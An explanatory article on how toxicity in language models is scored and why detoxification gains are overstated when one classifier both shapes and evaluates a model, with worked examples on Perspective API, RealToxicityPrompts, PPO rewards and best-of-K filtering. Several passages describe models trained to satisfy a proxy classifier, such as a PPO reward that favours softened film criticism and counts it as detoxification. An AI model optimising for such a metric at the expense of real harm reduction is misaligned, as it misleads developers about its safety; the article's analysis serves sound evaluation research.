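# Overstated detoxification gains when one classifier both trains and scores a language model

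## How toxicity in language models is measured

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given the opening of a text, called a prompt, it writes a continuation by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Some continuations are insulting, racist or threatening. Detoxification is any change to a model's data, training or decoding (the procedure that picks each next piece) meant to reduce such output. To test whether the change worked, developers mostly rely on a second program, a toxicity classifier, which scores how likely people are to find a text toxic. In many projects, the same classifier or a closely related one has already been used to change the model.

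Concern about toxic continuations grew as models trained on web text became fluent. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind study, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) credit Wallace and colleagues with first showing, in 2019, that artificial prompts could lead OpenAI's model GPT-2 to produce racist continuations. Artificial prompts are a poor guide to ordinary use, however. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) instead used sentence openings taken from real web pages. Even inoffensive openings led the models to produce toxic text, so an autocomplete tool built on such a model might produce an insult for someone who had typed nothing unusual.

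### From comments to a score

Most of this research uses the definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. Under that definition, a text is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave a discussion. The definition excludes other harms a language model can do, such as giving polite but false medical advice or showing a bias that is visible only across thousands of outputs.

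Building a classifier for this begins with comments and people. Several raters read each comment and say whether it is toxic, and the share who say yes becomes the comment's label. For Perspective the number of raters ran from 3 to 10, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), so that a comment which 6 of 10 raters called toxic got the label 0.6. The classifier then learns to predict labels from text. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Jigsaw's account of a later version, name cross-entropy as the quantity that training minimises. If a share $y$ of raters called a comment toxic and the classifier's score is $s$, the cross-entropy is

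$$-\left[\,y\log s+(1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right],$$

which is smallest when $s=y$. In principle, then, the score is a forecast of how a panel of raters would split.

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) reports that the first Perspective model was trained on 100,000 comments with ten annotations each. The later version that Lees and colleagues describe was trained on 38 million records, mostly in English, drawn from text that clients had sent to the service and labelled by human annotators.

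The raters who labelled Perspective API's training data used a broader definition of toxicity than the public one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a critical review of 241 papers that use or study the service. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the annotation scheme accepted either condition alone. A rude comment could therefore enter the training data as toxic even if it was unlikely to drive anyone away.

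Jigsaw built Perspective API for comment sections. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, describes news organisations that had shut their comment sections because they could not afford to sort through millions of comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists the intended uses: giving feedback to people as they write, helping moderators review comments, and letting readers filter what they see. It does not list scoring language models. Welbl and colleagues note that applying this kind of classifier to a language model's output takes it outside both its training domain and its intended use.

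### What a score of 0.7 means

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a Perspective score. Welbl and colleagues call the scores calibrated probabilities, which means that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 should be toxic, and that a higher score marks a text as more likely to be toxic, not more severely toxic. Gehman and colleagues take the same view because Jigsaw had adjusted the raw scores by isotonic regression, a method that fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. According to a passage of Perspective's documentation that a user quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.

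Hartmann and colleagues write that Jigsaw's toxicity scores do not correspond to any real-world quantity, such as how common toxic text is, how severe it is, or how much annotators agree. They argue this because Jigsaw normalised the scores on an artificial set of comments, half of them toxic and half not.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since a probability is always calibrated to a particular mix of texts. Suppose Perspective's scores are exactly right on a mix that is half toxic, which few people ever encounter. A score of 0.7 then means odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. If only one text in ten is toxic, and toxic and harmless texts otherwise look the same as before, the odds for a text with that score shrink by a factor of nine, to 7 to 27, and the probability of toxicity is about 0.21.

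*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) compared Perspective scores with human judgments. Five trained annotators each labelled 1,000 tweets addressed to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. The tweets were spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores, which the annotators did not see. By majority vote, tweets that scored around 0.7 had roughly a 0.2 probability of being toxic. The agreement with the calculation above is partly luck, because the most lenient annotator found 12 toxic tweets in the thousand and the strictest found 103. The scores still ranked the tweets reasonably well, with an area under the curve (the chance that a randomly drawn toxic text outscores a randomly drawn harmless one) of 0.899.

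*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a much larger survey, also found that high toxicity scores were too high. In the survey, 17,280 people in the United States rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. Only about half of the comments that scored 0.9 or more were toxic by the median rating. However, the researchers deliberately picked comments likely to divide people, so that figure can't be generalized to all comments.

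Neither study used text from a language model. Gehman and colleagues did run a small check on such text, acting as the judges themselves. On 100 web documents, most of them presumably written by people, their judgements agreed with Perspective's 88% of the time (correlation 0.83). On 100 texts from GPT-2, the agreement was 80% and the correlation 0.65. These samples are tiny, but the drop is what one would expect when a tool is used on text unlike the kind it was designed for.

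It seems safest to treat the score as a ranking. A higher score means that a text is more likely to be toxic, but a score of 0.5 can't be read as a 50% chance unless someone has checked this on texts of the same kind. The ranking can also shift over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored an established set of prompts, unchanged, with a later version of the service and found 49% fewer toxic ones.

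### The RealToxicityPrompts procedure

Gehman and colleagues released that set of prompts in 2020, and their way of using it became the usual test.

1. Take sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Score them with Perspective and draw 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. (Toxic sentences are rare online, and a plain random draw would contain few of them.)
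2. Cut each sentence in half and keep the first half as the prompt. Prompts average about 12 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Score the prompts too: about 22,000 reach 0.5 and count as toxic prompts, and about 77,000 count as non-toxic.
3. For each prompt, let the model under test write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The model picks each token partly at random, so the continuations differ.
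4. Score every continuation with Perspective.
5. Reduce the 25 scores for each prompt to two numbers, and average each of them over all prompts.

An invented prompt shows what the two numbers are. Let it be "When the referee blew the whistle, the man behind me", and suppose that 23 of the continuations score below 0.3, one scores 0.41 and one scores 0.64. The highest score is 0.64. The first metric, expected maximum toxicity, is the average of such highest scores over all prompts, and this prompt contributes 0.64 to it. The second, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. This prompt is a hit. With $s_{ij}$ for the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and $N$ prompts,

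$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le 25}s_{ij},\qquad \text{toxicity probability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[\max_{j\le 25}s_{ij}\ge 0.5\right].$$

Suppose a developer changes the model, and the score of a prompt's most toxic continuation falls from 0.64 to 0.48 while the other 24 scores stay the same. That one continuation lowers the prompt's contribution to expected maximum toxicity by a quarter. It also means the prompt no longer counts toward toxicity probability, because none of its continuations reaches the 0.5 threshold.

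The metrics depend only on the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt, so they can be high even when few continuations are toxic. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and 0.75 respectively. The 0.48 means that about half of the non-toxic prompts produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher, not that half of the continuations did. If every continuation had the same chance $p$ of reaching 0.5, at least one of 25 would do so with probability $1-(1-p)^{25}$, and 0.48 corresponds to a $p$ of about 2.6%. The true average rate is somewhat higher because prompts differ, but a rate of a few per cent is enough to produce 0.48.

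Welbl and colleagues observe that a 20-token continuation can give too little context for a judgement, and that stopping at a fixed length can cut a longer word down to "ass", which the classifier may wrongly score as toxic. The test itself also depends on Perspective, whose scores determined which sentences became prompts and which of those prompts count as toxic.

Researchers still use these tools, although Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used Perspective to score the output of seven models. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) also used it to score GPT-2 and a detoxified counterpart on RealToxicityPrompts and a second set of prompts.

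### Counting the classifier's mistakes

A classifier can overrate or underrate toxicity, and *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* gives examples of both. The comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though every rater found it harmless. Most of the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, relative to human raters, contained swearing that the raters did not mind. Among the 100 it underrated most, the largest group (39%) consisted of attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people. Spacing also changed the score, from 0.21 for "nofuckingbody" to 0.93 for the same words with spaces.

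Four terms are useful for tracking such mistakes. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 model outputs. "Flags" means a score of 0.5 or more, and human judgement counts as the truth.

| | People judge it toxic | People judge it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of outputs that people judge toxic, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of toxic outputs that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are toxic, 80 of 125, or 64%.

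Precision depends on prevalence even when the classifier stays the same, because it combines both columns of the table, whereas sensitivity and the false-positive rate each use only one. Suppose detoxification reduces the number of toxic outputs from 100 to 10, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. The classifier now flags 8 toxic outputs and about 50 harmless ones, so precision drops to 14%. In this case the classifier understates the improvement, because the flagged share falls by just over half, from 12.5% to 5.8%, while the toxicity that people would find falls by nine tenths.

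The worst-of-25 metrics further magnify the effect of false positives. If errors occurred at random, a false-positive rate of 1% would give a toxicity probability of 22% to a model that never wrote anything toxic.

So an imperfect classifier does not by itself exaggerate the gain. The example assumed that sensitivity and the false-positive rate were the same before and after detoxification, which may be a fair assumption if the classifier had no part in changing the model. The assumption is much harder to defend if the classifier was used to select what the model learned from or could output. A text can score low because it is harmless or because it is toxic in a way the classifier misses, so a lower score from the same classifier may not mean that the model is less toxic. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate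 language models, and they describe cases in which it did both for the same model.

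## Where the classifier enters training, and what it shares with the scorer

Developers use a toxicity classifier's scores to choose a language model's training documents, update its parameters, or select which of its outputs users see. At some of these stages the scores come directly from Perspective or a similar service, and at others from a small purpose-built classifier or a pair of models trained on labelled comments.

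### Six routes from a score to a model

At the earliest stage of training, developers can use the classifier to filter the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. They score every document, delete those above a threshold and train a new model on the rest. The classifier does not score the model's own output at this stage. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind report filtering this way with Perspective, and Cohere describes a related pipeline. The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried kept only 22% of the documents.

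Few groups can afford to train a large model from scratch, so a cheaper variant, called domain-adaptive pretraining, continues training a finished model on a small, clean sample. Gehman and colleagues made such a sample by scoring OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text, with Perspective and keeping the least toxic 2% of documents. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) followed the same procedure in *DEXPERTS*, which gave them about 150,000 documents, or 63 million tokens. After the extra training, GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts dropped from 0.52 to 0.36. Perspective both selected the training documents and produced the scores behind these two figures.

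A developer can also filter what the model writes. In best-of-K filtering, the model writes K continuations of a prompt, the classifier scores them all, and the user gets the one with the lowest score. Some versions stop as soon as a continuation scores below a set threshold, which saves computation. Filtering doesn't change the model's parameters, so the old behaviour returns if someone switches the filter off.

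Plug-and-play language models (PPLM) intervene earlier, while the model is still working out its next token. At that point the text so far exists inside the model as a long list of numbers, its hidden representation $h$. PPLM adds a small classifier that predicts toxicity from $h$. The classifier's gradient gives the direction in which a slight change to $h$ would lower the predicted toxicity fastest, and PPLM moves $h$ that way, with a penalty for straying from what the model would otherwise have written. In outline, it looks for a change $\delta$ that makes

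$$-\log p(\text{non-toxic}\mid h+\delta)\;+\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_{h+\delta}\,\|\,P_h\right)$$

small. Here $P_h$ is the model's distribution over next tokens given $h$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two distributions lie apart, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The next token then comes from the shifted distribution. All this is slow, and Liu and colleagues tested PPLM on 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000 because of the cost. Perspective couldn't do this job, since it returns a score for a text and no gradient. The steering classifier and the scoring classifier are therefore different models, though both may have learned from similar comments.

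DExperts, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, seems at first to need no classifier. They took comments from a public competition that Jigsaw had run on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, where human annotators had labelled each comment. One copy of GPT-2, the expert, learned from about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. Another, the anti-expert, learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. When the main model picks a token $x$, the two copies adjust its probability $P(x)$:

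$$\tilde P(x)\;\propto\;P(x)\left(\frac{P^{+}(x)}{P^{-}(x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $P^{+}$ comes from the expert, $P^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$, which Liu and colleagues set to 2, controls the strength.

Their illustration uses the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main model gives "her" a probability of 0.4 and "his" 0.2. The expert gives them 0.1 and 0.3, and the anti-expert gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1/3 for "her", or 1/9 after squaring, and 1.5 for "his", or 2.25 after squaring. "Her" starts twice as likely as "his" and ends up about a tenth as likely.

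The ratio acts as a classifier. Multiplied over all the tokens of a text, it gives the odds that the text came from the non-toxic comments rather than the toxic ones, assuming both were equally likely beforehand. GeDi, an earlier method in the same comparison, classifies explicitly. It applies Bayes' rule to a language model that can write in either class to get a class probability for every possible next token.

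Reinforcement learning uses the classifier's score as a reward. The model writes a response, the classifier scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) changes the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. A penalty discourages drift from a frozen copy of the original model. Training uses prompts and scores but no example answers, and the trained model runs without the classifier. The classifier repeatedly scores the model's own writing during training, which reinforces a response that earns a high reward by mistake as much as one that deserves it.

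### One model as both reward and metric

Fernando (2023), in *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries*, gives a clear example of a classifier in both roles. The notebook uses PPO to make FLAN-T5, a Google model, write less toxic summaries of conversations. The reward comes from Meta's hate-speech classifier, which is built on the language model RoBERTa. For each text this classifier computes two raw numbers, $z_n$ for "not hate" and $z_h$ for "hate". The reward is $z_n$. The toxicity score that Fernando uses to measure progress is

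$$\frac{e^{z_h}}{e^{z_n}+e^{z_h}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_n-z_h}}.$$

Training pushes $z_n$ up, so the reported toxicity falls unless $z_h$ rises by at least as much. Fernando acknowledges that the scores come "directly from the reward model".

Two test sentences in the notebook show what such a loop can reward. A summary in which someone tells Tommy that he didn't like the movie gets a reward of 3.11 and a toxicity score of 0.004. When the movie is instead "terrible, dumb and stupid", the reward falls to −0.69 and the toxicity score rises to 0.74. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* gives the classifier's definition of hate as abusive speech that targets group characteristics, such as ethnic origin, religion or gender, which doesn't cover insults to a film. The reward would therefore favour summaries that soften a harsh opinion of a film, and the metric would count the softening as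 detoxification.

There was little hate to remove in any case, since the mean toxicity before training was 0.03 over 11 conversations. Fernando scored each conversation together with its summary, so part of that 0.03 comes from the conversation rather than the summary.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and writes software for training them, has published a better-known example of the same technique, *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*. It uses the same RoBERTa classifier to provide the reward. Hugging Face also used the classifier to help choose the smallest model for the experiment, GPT-Neo 125M, which had the highest toxicity score of four candidates. According to the page, the final results come from "evaluate's toxicity metric", which uses the same RoBERTa classifier by default. A reader would naturally conclude that one model served as both reward and metric.

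The evaluation script, *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (younesbelkada, 2023), loads a different classifier by name, and the metric's source code from Hugging Face confirms that a named model replaces the default. The script uses the same dataset, 400 samples and 30 new tokens per response as the published test, so it very probably produced the published results.

The replacement is a Danish model. DaNLP's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection* describes it as detecting whether a Danish text is offensive, but the detoxified models wrote English. On the measurement card from Hugging Face, the Danish model gives "he is a douchebag" a score of 0.0203 and "she went to the library" 0.0176. RoBERTa gives the same sentences 0.8564 and 0.0002. After PPO, the mean toxicity of a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters fell from 0.188 to 0.092, and that of GPT-J,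 with 6 billion, from 0.170 to 0.151. If the Danish model produced these numbers, it is hard to say what they measure. The scorer was independent of the reward, but that is of little use when it scores an insult almost the same as a harmless sentence.

### What two classifiers can have in common

Most projects fall between those two examples. The training and scoring classifiers are different models, but they share labels, instructions or a definition. The table orders these cases from most to least dependent. Where no published study supplied a pairing, the table combines two existing tools.

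| Shared by both sides | What shapes the model | What scores the result | Published use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Meta's RoBERTa hate-speech classifier, as reward | The same classifier | Yes, by Fernando |
| The labelled comments | DExperts' expert and anti-expert, from Jigsaw's Kaggle comments | Detoxify, an open classifier that learned from Jigsaw's Kaggle comments | Illustrative pairing |
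| The labelling instructions | Perspective, as a filter on training text | New ratings by people who followed a slightly adapted version of Perspective's instructions | Yes, by Welbl and colleagues |
| The definition of toxicity | Perspective, as a filter on training text | Llama Guard, a safety classifier that takes its definition from a written policy, here Perspective's | Illustrative pairing |

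A developer could easily choose Detoxify to check DExperts, because AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers it as a built-in detector for scoring language models. The developer might well believe the check was independent.

Each step down the table removes one source of shared error. When the same model trains and scores the language model, every error is shared, including quirks such as a score that jumps when someone puts spaces in a word. Two classifiers trained separately on the same comments may have different quirks, but both are exposed to any pattern in those comments. For example, Jigsaw's early evaluations, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, found that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Welbl and colleagues point to research that traces this kind of error to the training data, where identity terms appear more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. A second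 classifier trained on the same data would learn from the same imbalance.

New labels can correct for the careless raters or the odd selection of comments in the first set, but not for the instructions, because new raters who follow them will also mark comments as toxic for rudeness alone. Sharing only a definition between the classifier and the scorer removes that problem too, but both will still miss any harm that the definition leaves out.

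This order reflects how people built the instruments, not how often they make the same mistakes. Two classifiers from separate teams could both have learned to treat swearing as toxic, and would then mislabel the same friendly sentences that contain swear words.

Sometimes nobody outside the company that made the scorer can tell what a pair shares. Liu and colleagues used Perspective to score DExperts, whose expert models were trained on comments from Jigsaw's competition. Jigsaw did not document its data sources well enough for outsiders to check whether Perspective was trained on those comments too, so the pair may share the labelled comments or only the instructions used to label them.

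### The review of 241 papers

Hartmann and colleagues provide the broadest survey of Perspective's use in research. They searched three academic databases, followed up citations from well-known datasets, and grouped the resulting 241 papers by how they used Perspective.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test or compare against, in research on detecting toxicity | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
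| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective | 18 |

These counts don't show how many of the 241 papers used Perspective for both filtering and evaluation, because each paper has exactly one label. The review gives the DeepMind study by Welbl and colleagues as an example of filtering, although that study also scored its models with Perspective. The labels also involved some judgement. A language model that checked them agreed with the first author on 80% of the types of use, though the team changed only three after going back to the papers.

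The review's argument about circular evaluation has three steps.

1. Researchers use Perspective's scores as labels, either to build datasets for training toxicity classifiers or to steer what a language model writes.
2. They test the models that learned from those labels against Perspective's own scores, or on benchmarks that Perspective helped to label.
3. Perspective then scores the language models that grew out of its labels.

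Researchers turn scores into yes-or-no labels using cut-offs, such as 0.7, that they often don't report. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags a harmless dialect phrase. A classifier that learns from its labels will flag the phrase too, and this counts as correct in a test against Perspective's scores. A language model that has learned to avoid the phrase also gets a better score for doing so. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the loop hides errors at both ends and amplifies them.

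The review's reasoning about how the loop can arise is sound, and it shows that the conditions for the loop were common, but it does not measure the loop's effect on any particular result. In their limitations section, Hartmann and colleagues say that their claims about the loop rest on "convergent qualitative evidence" and the literature search, and they leave a quantitative test to later work. One of their examples also fits poorly, since they list DExperts among the methods that learned from Perspective's scores, while Liu and colleagues describe the comments behind it as human-annotated. The domain-adaptive pretraining in the same paper does fit, because it used Perspective both to select its documents and to score its results.

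### Why developers reuse a classifier

The most obvious practical advantage of reuse is its low cost. A full run of RealToxicityPrompts produces 2.5 million texts for a single model. Perspective scored texts for free, in about a tenth of a second each, so a developer who sent them one at a time would finish in three days. No research group could pay people to read that much, and Welbl and colleagues note that rating toxic text is also an emotional burden. Reinforcement learning needs scores throughout training, because every step produces new responses. Fernando cites the expense of human labellers as the reason for using a reward model.

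A common scorer also lets researchers compare results across papers. Welbl and colleagues adopted Perspective's definition partly for this reason, and both RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, use its scores. These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because according to Hartmann and colleagues, the rescoring by Pozzobon and colleagues also changed the ranking of the 37 models on HELM's toxicity test. Teams could also compare results just as well if they all scored with the same classifier but kept it out of training.

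One reason to use the scorer in training is that the training target then matches the metric. Welbl and colleagues considered filtering their training data with a toxicity classifier built on the language model BERT, but chose Perspective because it most closely matched the target of their automatic evaluation. That choice is sensible for lowering the Perspective score, but it helps produce text that people find less toxic only where their judgments agree with Perspective's. To filter the model's outputs, they chose the BERT classifier, specifically to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation.

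Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *DETOXIFYING LLMs VIA REPRESENTATION ERASURE-BASED PREFERENCE OPTIMIZATION*, report their results as Perspective scores. They train a model until its internal representations of toxic and harmless continuations look alike. On RealToxicityPrompts, the average score fell from 0.51 to 0.19 for the smallest GPT-2 and from 0.49 to 0.22 for Google's Gemma 2B. The training used pairs of toxic and harmless continuations and did not use Perspective scores as a reward, so how closely training and scoring are linked depends on how someone sorted the continuations into toxic and harmless.

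## The arithmetic of filtering and scoring with one classifier

Best-of-K filtering is the easiest of these routes to analyse because neither the language model nor the classifier changes. The measured gain is the fall in toxicity by the classifier's scores, and the true gain is the fall by human judgement. With both models fixed, the two gains can differ only because the classifier makes ordinary mistakes and the developer uses it both to filter outputs and to score them.

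### What gets past the filter

Let $p$ be the prevalence of toxic outputs, $s$ the classifier's sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate. A share $p(1-s)$ of all outputs is toxic but unflagged, and a share $(1-p)(1-f)$ is harmless and unflagged. The toxic share among unflagged outputs, or residual toxicity, is therefore

$$r=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

In disease testing, this quantity is the chance that someone who tests negative has the disease. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives its complement, the negative predictive value, as a standard result.

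The example throughout is the invented classifier from earlier, with $p=10\%$, $s=0.8$ and $f=0.05$. Before filtering, it flags 12.5% of outputs, made up of 8 percentage points of toxic text and 4.5 of harmless text. The other 87.5% includes 2 percentage points of toxic text, so $r$ is 2/87.5, or about 2.3%.

Suppose the model writes four continuations of each prompt, and the filter returns one that the classifier does not flag. A flagged text reaches the user only if the classifier flags all four, which happens with probability $0.125^4$, or about 0.02%. Measured by the classifier, toxicity falls 512-fold, from 12.5% to about 0.02%. Measured by human judgement, it falls 4.3-fold, from 10% to about 2.3%.

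For any number of continuations $K$, with $q=ps+(1-p)f$ for the flag rate before filtering, the true toxicity of the returned text is

$$(1-q^K)\,r+q^K\,\frac{ps}{q}.$$

The last fraction is the classifier's precision, 64% here, and it applies in the rare case when the user gets a flagged text.

| K | Classifier's flag rate | True toxicity | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 10% | none | none |
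| 2 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 8-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 3 | 0.20% | 2.4% | 64-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 4 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 512-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 8 | 0.000006% | 2.3% | 2.1-million-fold | 4.4-fold |

As sampling increases, the measured gain grows without limit, but the true gain levels off at $p/r=(1-q)/(1-s)=4.375$ because the classifier doesn't detect the toxic text that remains.

A stricter threshold raises the ceiling. Welbl and colleagues also sampled up to four continuations, and their filter accepted a text immediately only if it scored below 0.01. Suppose a similarly strict threshold raised the invented classifier's sensitivity to 0.95 and its false-positive rate to 0.30. The ceiling would then be 0.635/0.05, or 12.7-fold, but the filter would reject three in ten harmless texts.

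The calculation treats all unflagged outputs alike. A filter that returns the lowest-scoring output does somewhat better if the scores still rank texts correctly among low-scoring texts. Choosing the lowest score doesn't help with a blind spot, a kind of toxic text that the classifier regularly scores as harmless.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling in computer programming. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of small coding tasks, and accepted those that passed the task's unit tests (short automatic checks). They then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. Some failed, and weaker models' programs failed more often. Stroebl and colleagues note that these gaps "would have been invisible" if the original tests had served as both filter and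 benchmark. Their experiments concern code, but they argue that the ceiling applies wherever a filter sometimes passes bad output. The formula for $r$ gives one reason weaker models did worse, since residual toxicity rises with prevalence. If 30% of a model's text were toxic, 8.3% of the text that passed the same filter would still be toxic.

### Prompts that differ

The 512-fold figure depends on independent draws and the same 10% chance of toxic text on every prompt. The draws for a single prompt are independent if the model samples each continuation from scratch. The uniform rate is unrealistic, because the unmodified model that Welbl and colleagues tested had a toxicity probability of 0.87 on toxic prompts and 0.44 on non-toxic ones.

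Suppose instead that one prompt in ten produces toxic text 55% of the time and the other nine produce it 5% of the time. The average is still 10%, and the classifier still flags 12.5% of outputs before filtering. After best-of-4 filtering, it flags 0.46%, a 27-fold gain, while true toxicity is 3.4%, a 3-fold gain. The measured gain is therefore nine times the true one. Almost all the remaining flags come from the prompts with the 55% rate, where the classifier flags all four continuations 4.6% of the time. The earlier 512-fold gain is the maximum, because any variation between prompts lowers the measured gain.

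Provocative prompts also make the accepted outputs less trustworthy. In the programming experiments, the share of wrong programs among accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks early, leaving the hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same pattern for filtered mathematical solutions, where the expected share of wrong answers among accepted ones rises steadily with $N$, the number of attempts needed before one passes. For a prompt on which 90% of continuations are toxic, the invented classifier passes 27.5% of them, and about two thirds of those are toxic. A developer looking for missed toxicity could therefore start with the prompts on which the filter rejected the most attempts.

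### Missed toxicity and discarded harmless text

The classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and which of them does more to overstate the gain depends on how the developer reports it.

Filtering lowers the flag rate by 12.5 percentage points and true toxicity by 7.7. Of the 4.8-point difference, 4.5 points come from discarding harmless text that the classifier had wrongly flagged. Removing this text lowers the flag rate but not true toxicity. The other 0.3 points come from replacements that are toxic but unflagged, which raise the share of such text from 2.0% to 2.3% of outputs.

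The overstatement, measured as a ratio, comes from the toxic text that the classifier misses. The table compares the hypothetical classifier with two better ones, one that never misses toxic text and one that never flags harmless text, again with a prevalence of 10% and best-of-4 filtering.

| Classifier | Measured fall | True fall | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both mistakes ($s=0.8$, $f=0.05$) | 12.5 points | 7.7 points | 512-fold | 4.3-fold |
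| Misses nothing ($s=1$, $f=0.05$) | 14.5 points | 10.0 points | 328-fold | 328-fold |
| Raises no false alarms ($s=0.8$, $f=0$) | 8.0 points | 7.8 points | 1,953-fold | 4.6-fold |

A classifier that misses no toxic text correctly measures the ratio of toxicity before and after filtering, because toxic text makes up the same share of its flags both times. But its false alarms make it overstate the fall in percentage points by nearly half. A classifier with no false alarms is almost right about the fall in points but far off on the ratio. False alarms are therefore the main source of error when a developer writes that toxicity fell "by 12 points", and misses are the main source when a developer writes "500 times less toxic".

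### A second classifier with independent errors

Suppose the developer scores the filtered outputs with another classifier that has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate but makes its mistakes independently. Its chance of flagging a text then depends only on whether the text is toxic, not on the training classifier's verdict. The new classifier flags four fifths of the 2.3% of outputs that are toxic, or 1.8 percentage points, and one in twenty of the 97.7% that are harmless, or 4.9 points. Its flag rate is therefore 6.7%.

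This classifier would also have flagged 12.5% before filtering, so by its count toxicity has fallen by 46%, when the true fall is 77%. It understates the gain. The flag rate of any classifier with stable error rates is

$$f+(s-f)\,p,$$

so each point of true improvement lowers it by only $s-f$, here three quarters of a point. The flag rate can't drop below $f$ either, even if the model never writes anything toxic.

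Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the direction of this bias for language models that grade other models' answers. Raw rates are too high when what is being counted is rare and too low when it is common. False positives and false negatives cancel at a prevalence of $f/(f+1-s)$, or 20% for the invented classifier. Most detoxified models should have toxicity rates well below that, so a classifier with independent errors would make them look more toxic than they are.

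Precision, $sp/[sp+(1-p)f]$, again falls with prevalence, here from 64% to about 27%. Below a prevalence of $f/(s+f)$, or 5.9%, most flags are false alarms. A high proportion of false alarms after strong detoxification, which Welbl and colleagues observed, therefore does not by itself show that the classifier's error rates have changed.

### Correcting the flag rate

If the error rates are known, the formula for the flag rate can be solved for prevalence:

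$$\hat p=\frac{\text{flag rate}-f}{s-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in this form for estimating how often a language model fails. In the example, the estimator gives (12.5 − 5)/0.75 = 10% before filtering and (6.7 − 5)/0.75 = 2.3% afterwards, which recovers the true 4.3-fold gain.

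The correction is simple, but when toxicity is rare, small errors in $f$ can make the corrected estimate unreliable. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false-positive rate at 3.1%. The correction reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, because the validation study had included only 32 women without HIV.

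A developer would face the same trouble when estimating the second classifier's error rates from a small set of human labels. With 200 of the filtered outputs labeled, the corrected figure of 2.3% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, even if the classifier then scores millions of outputs. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 points takes about 5,000 labels.

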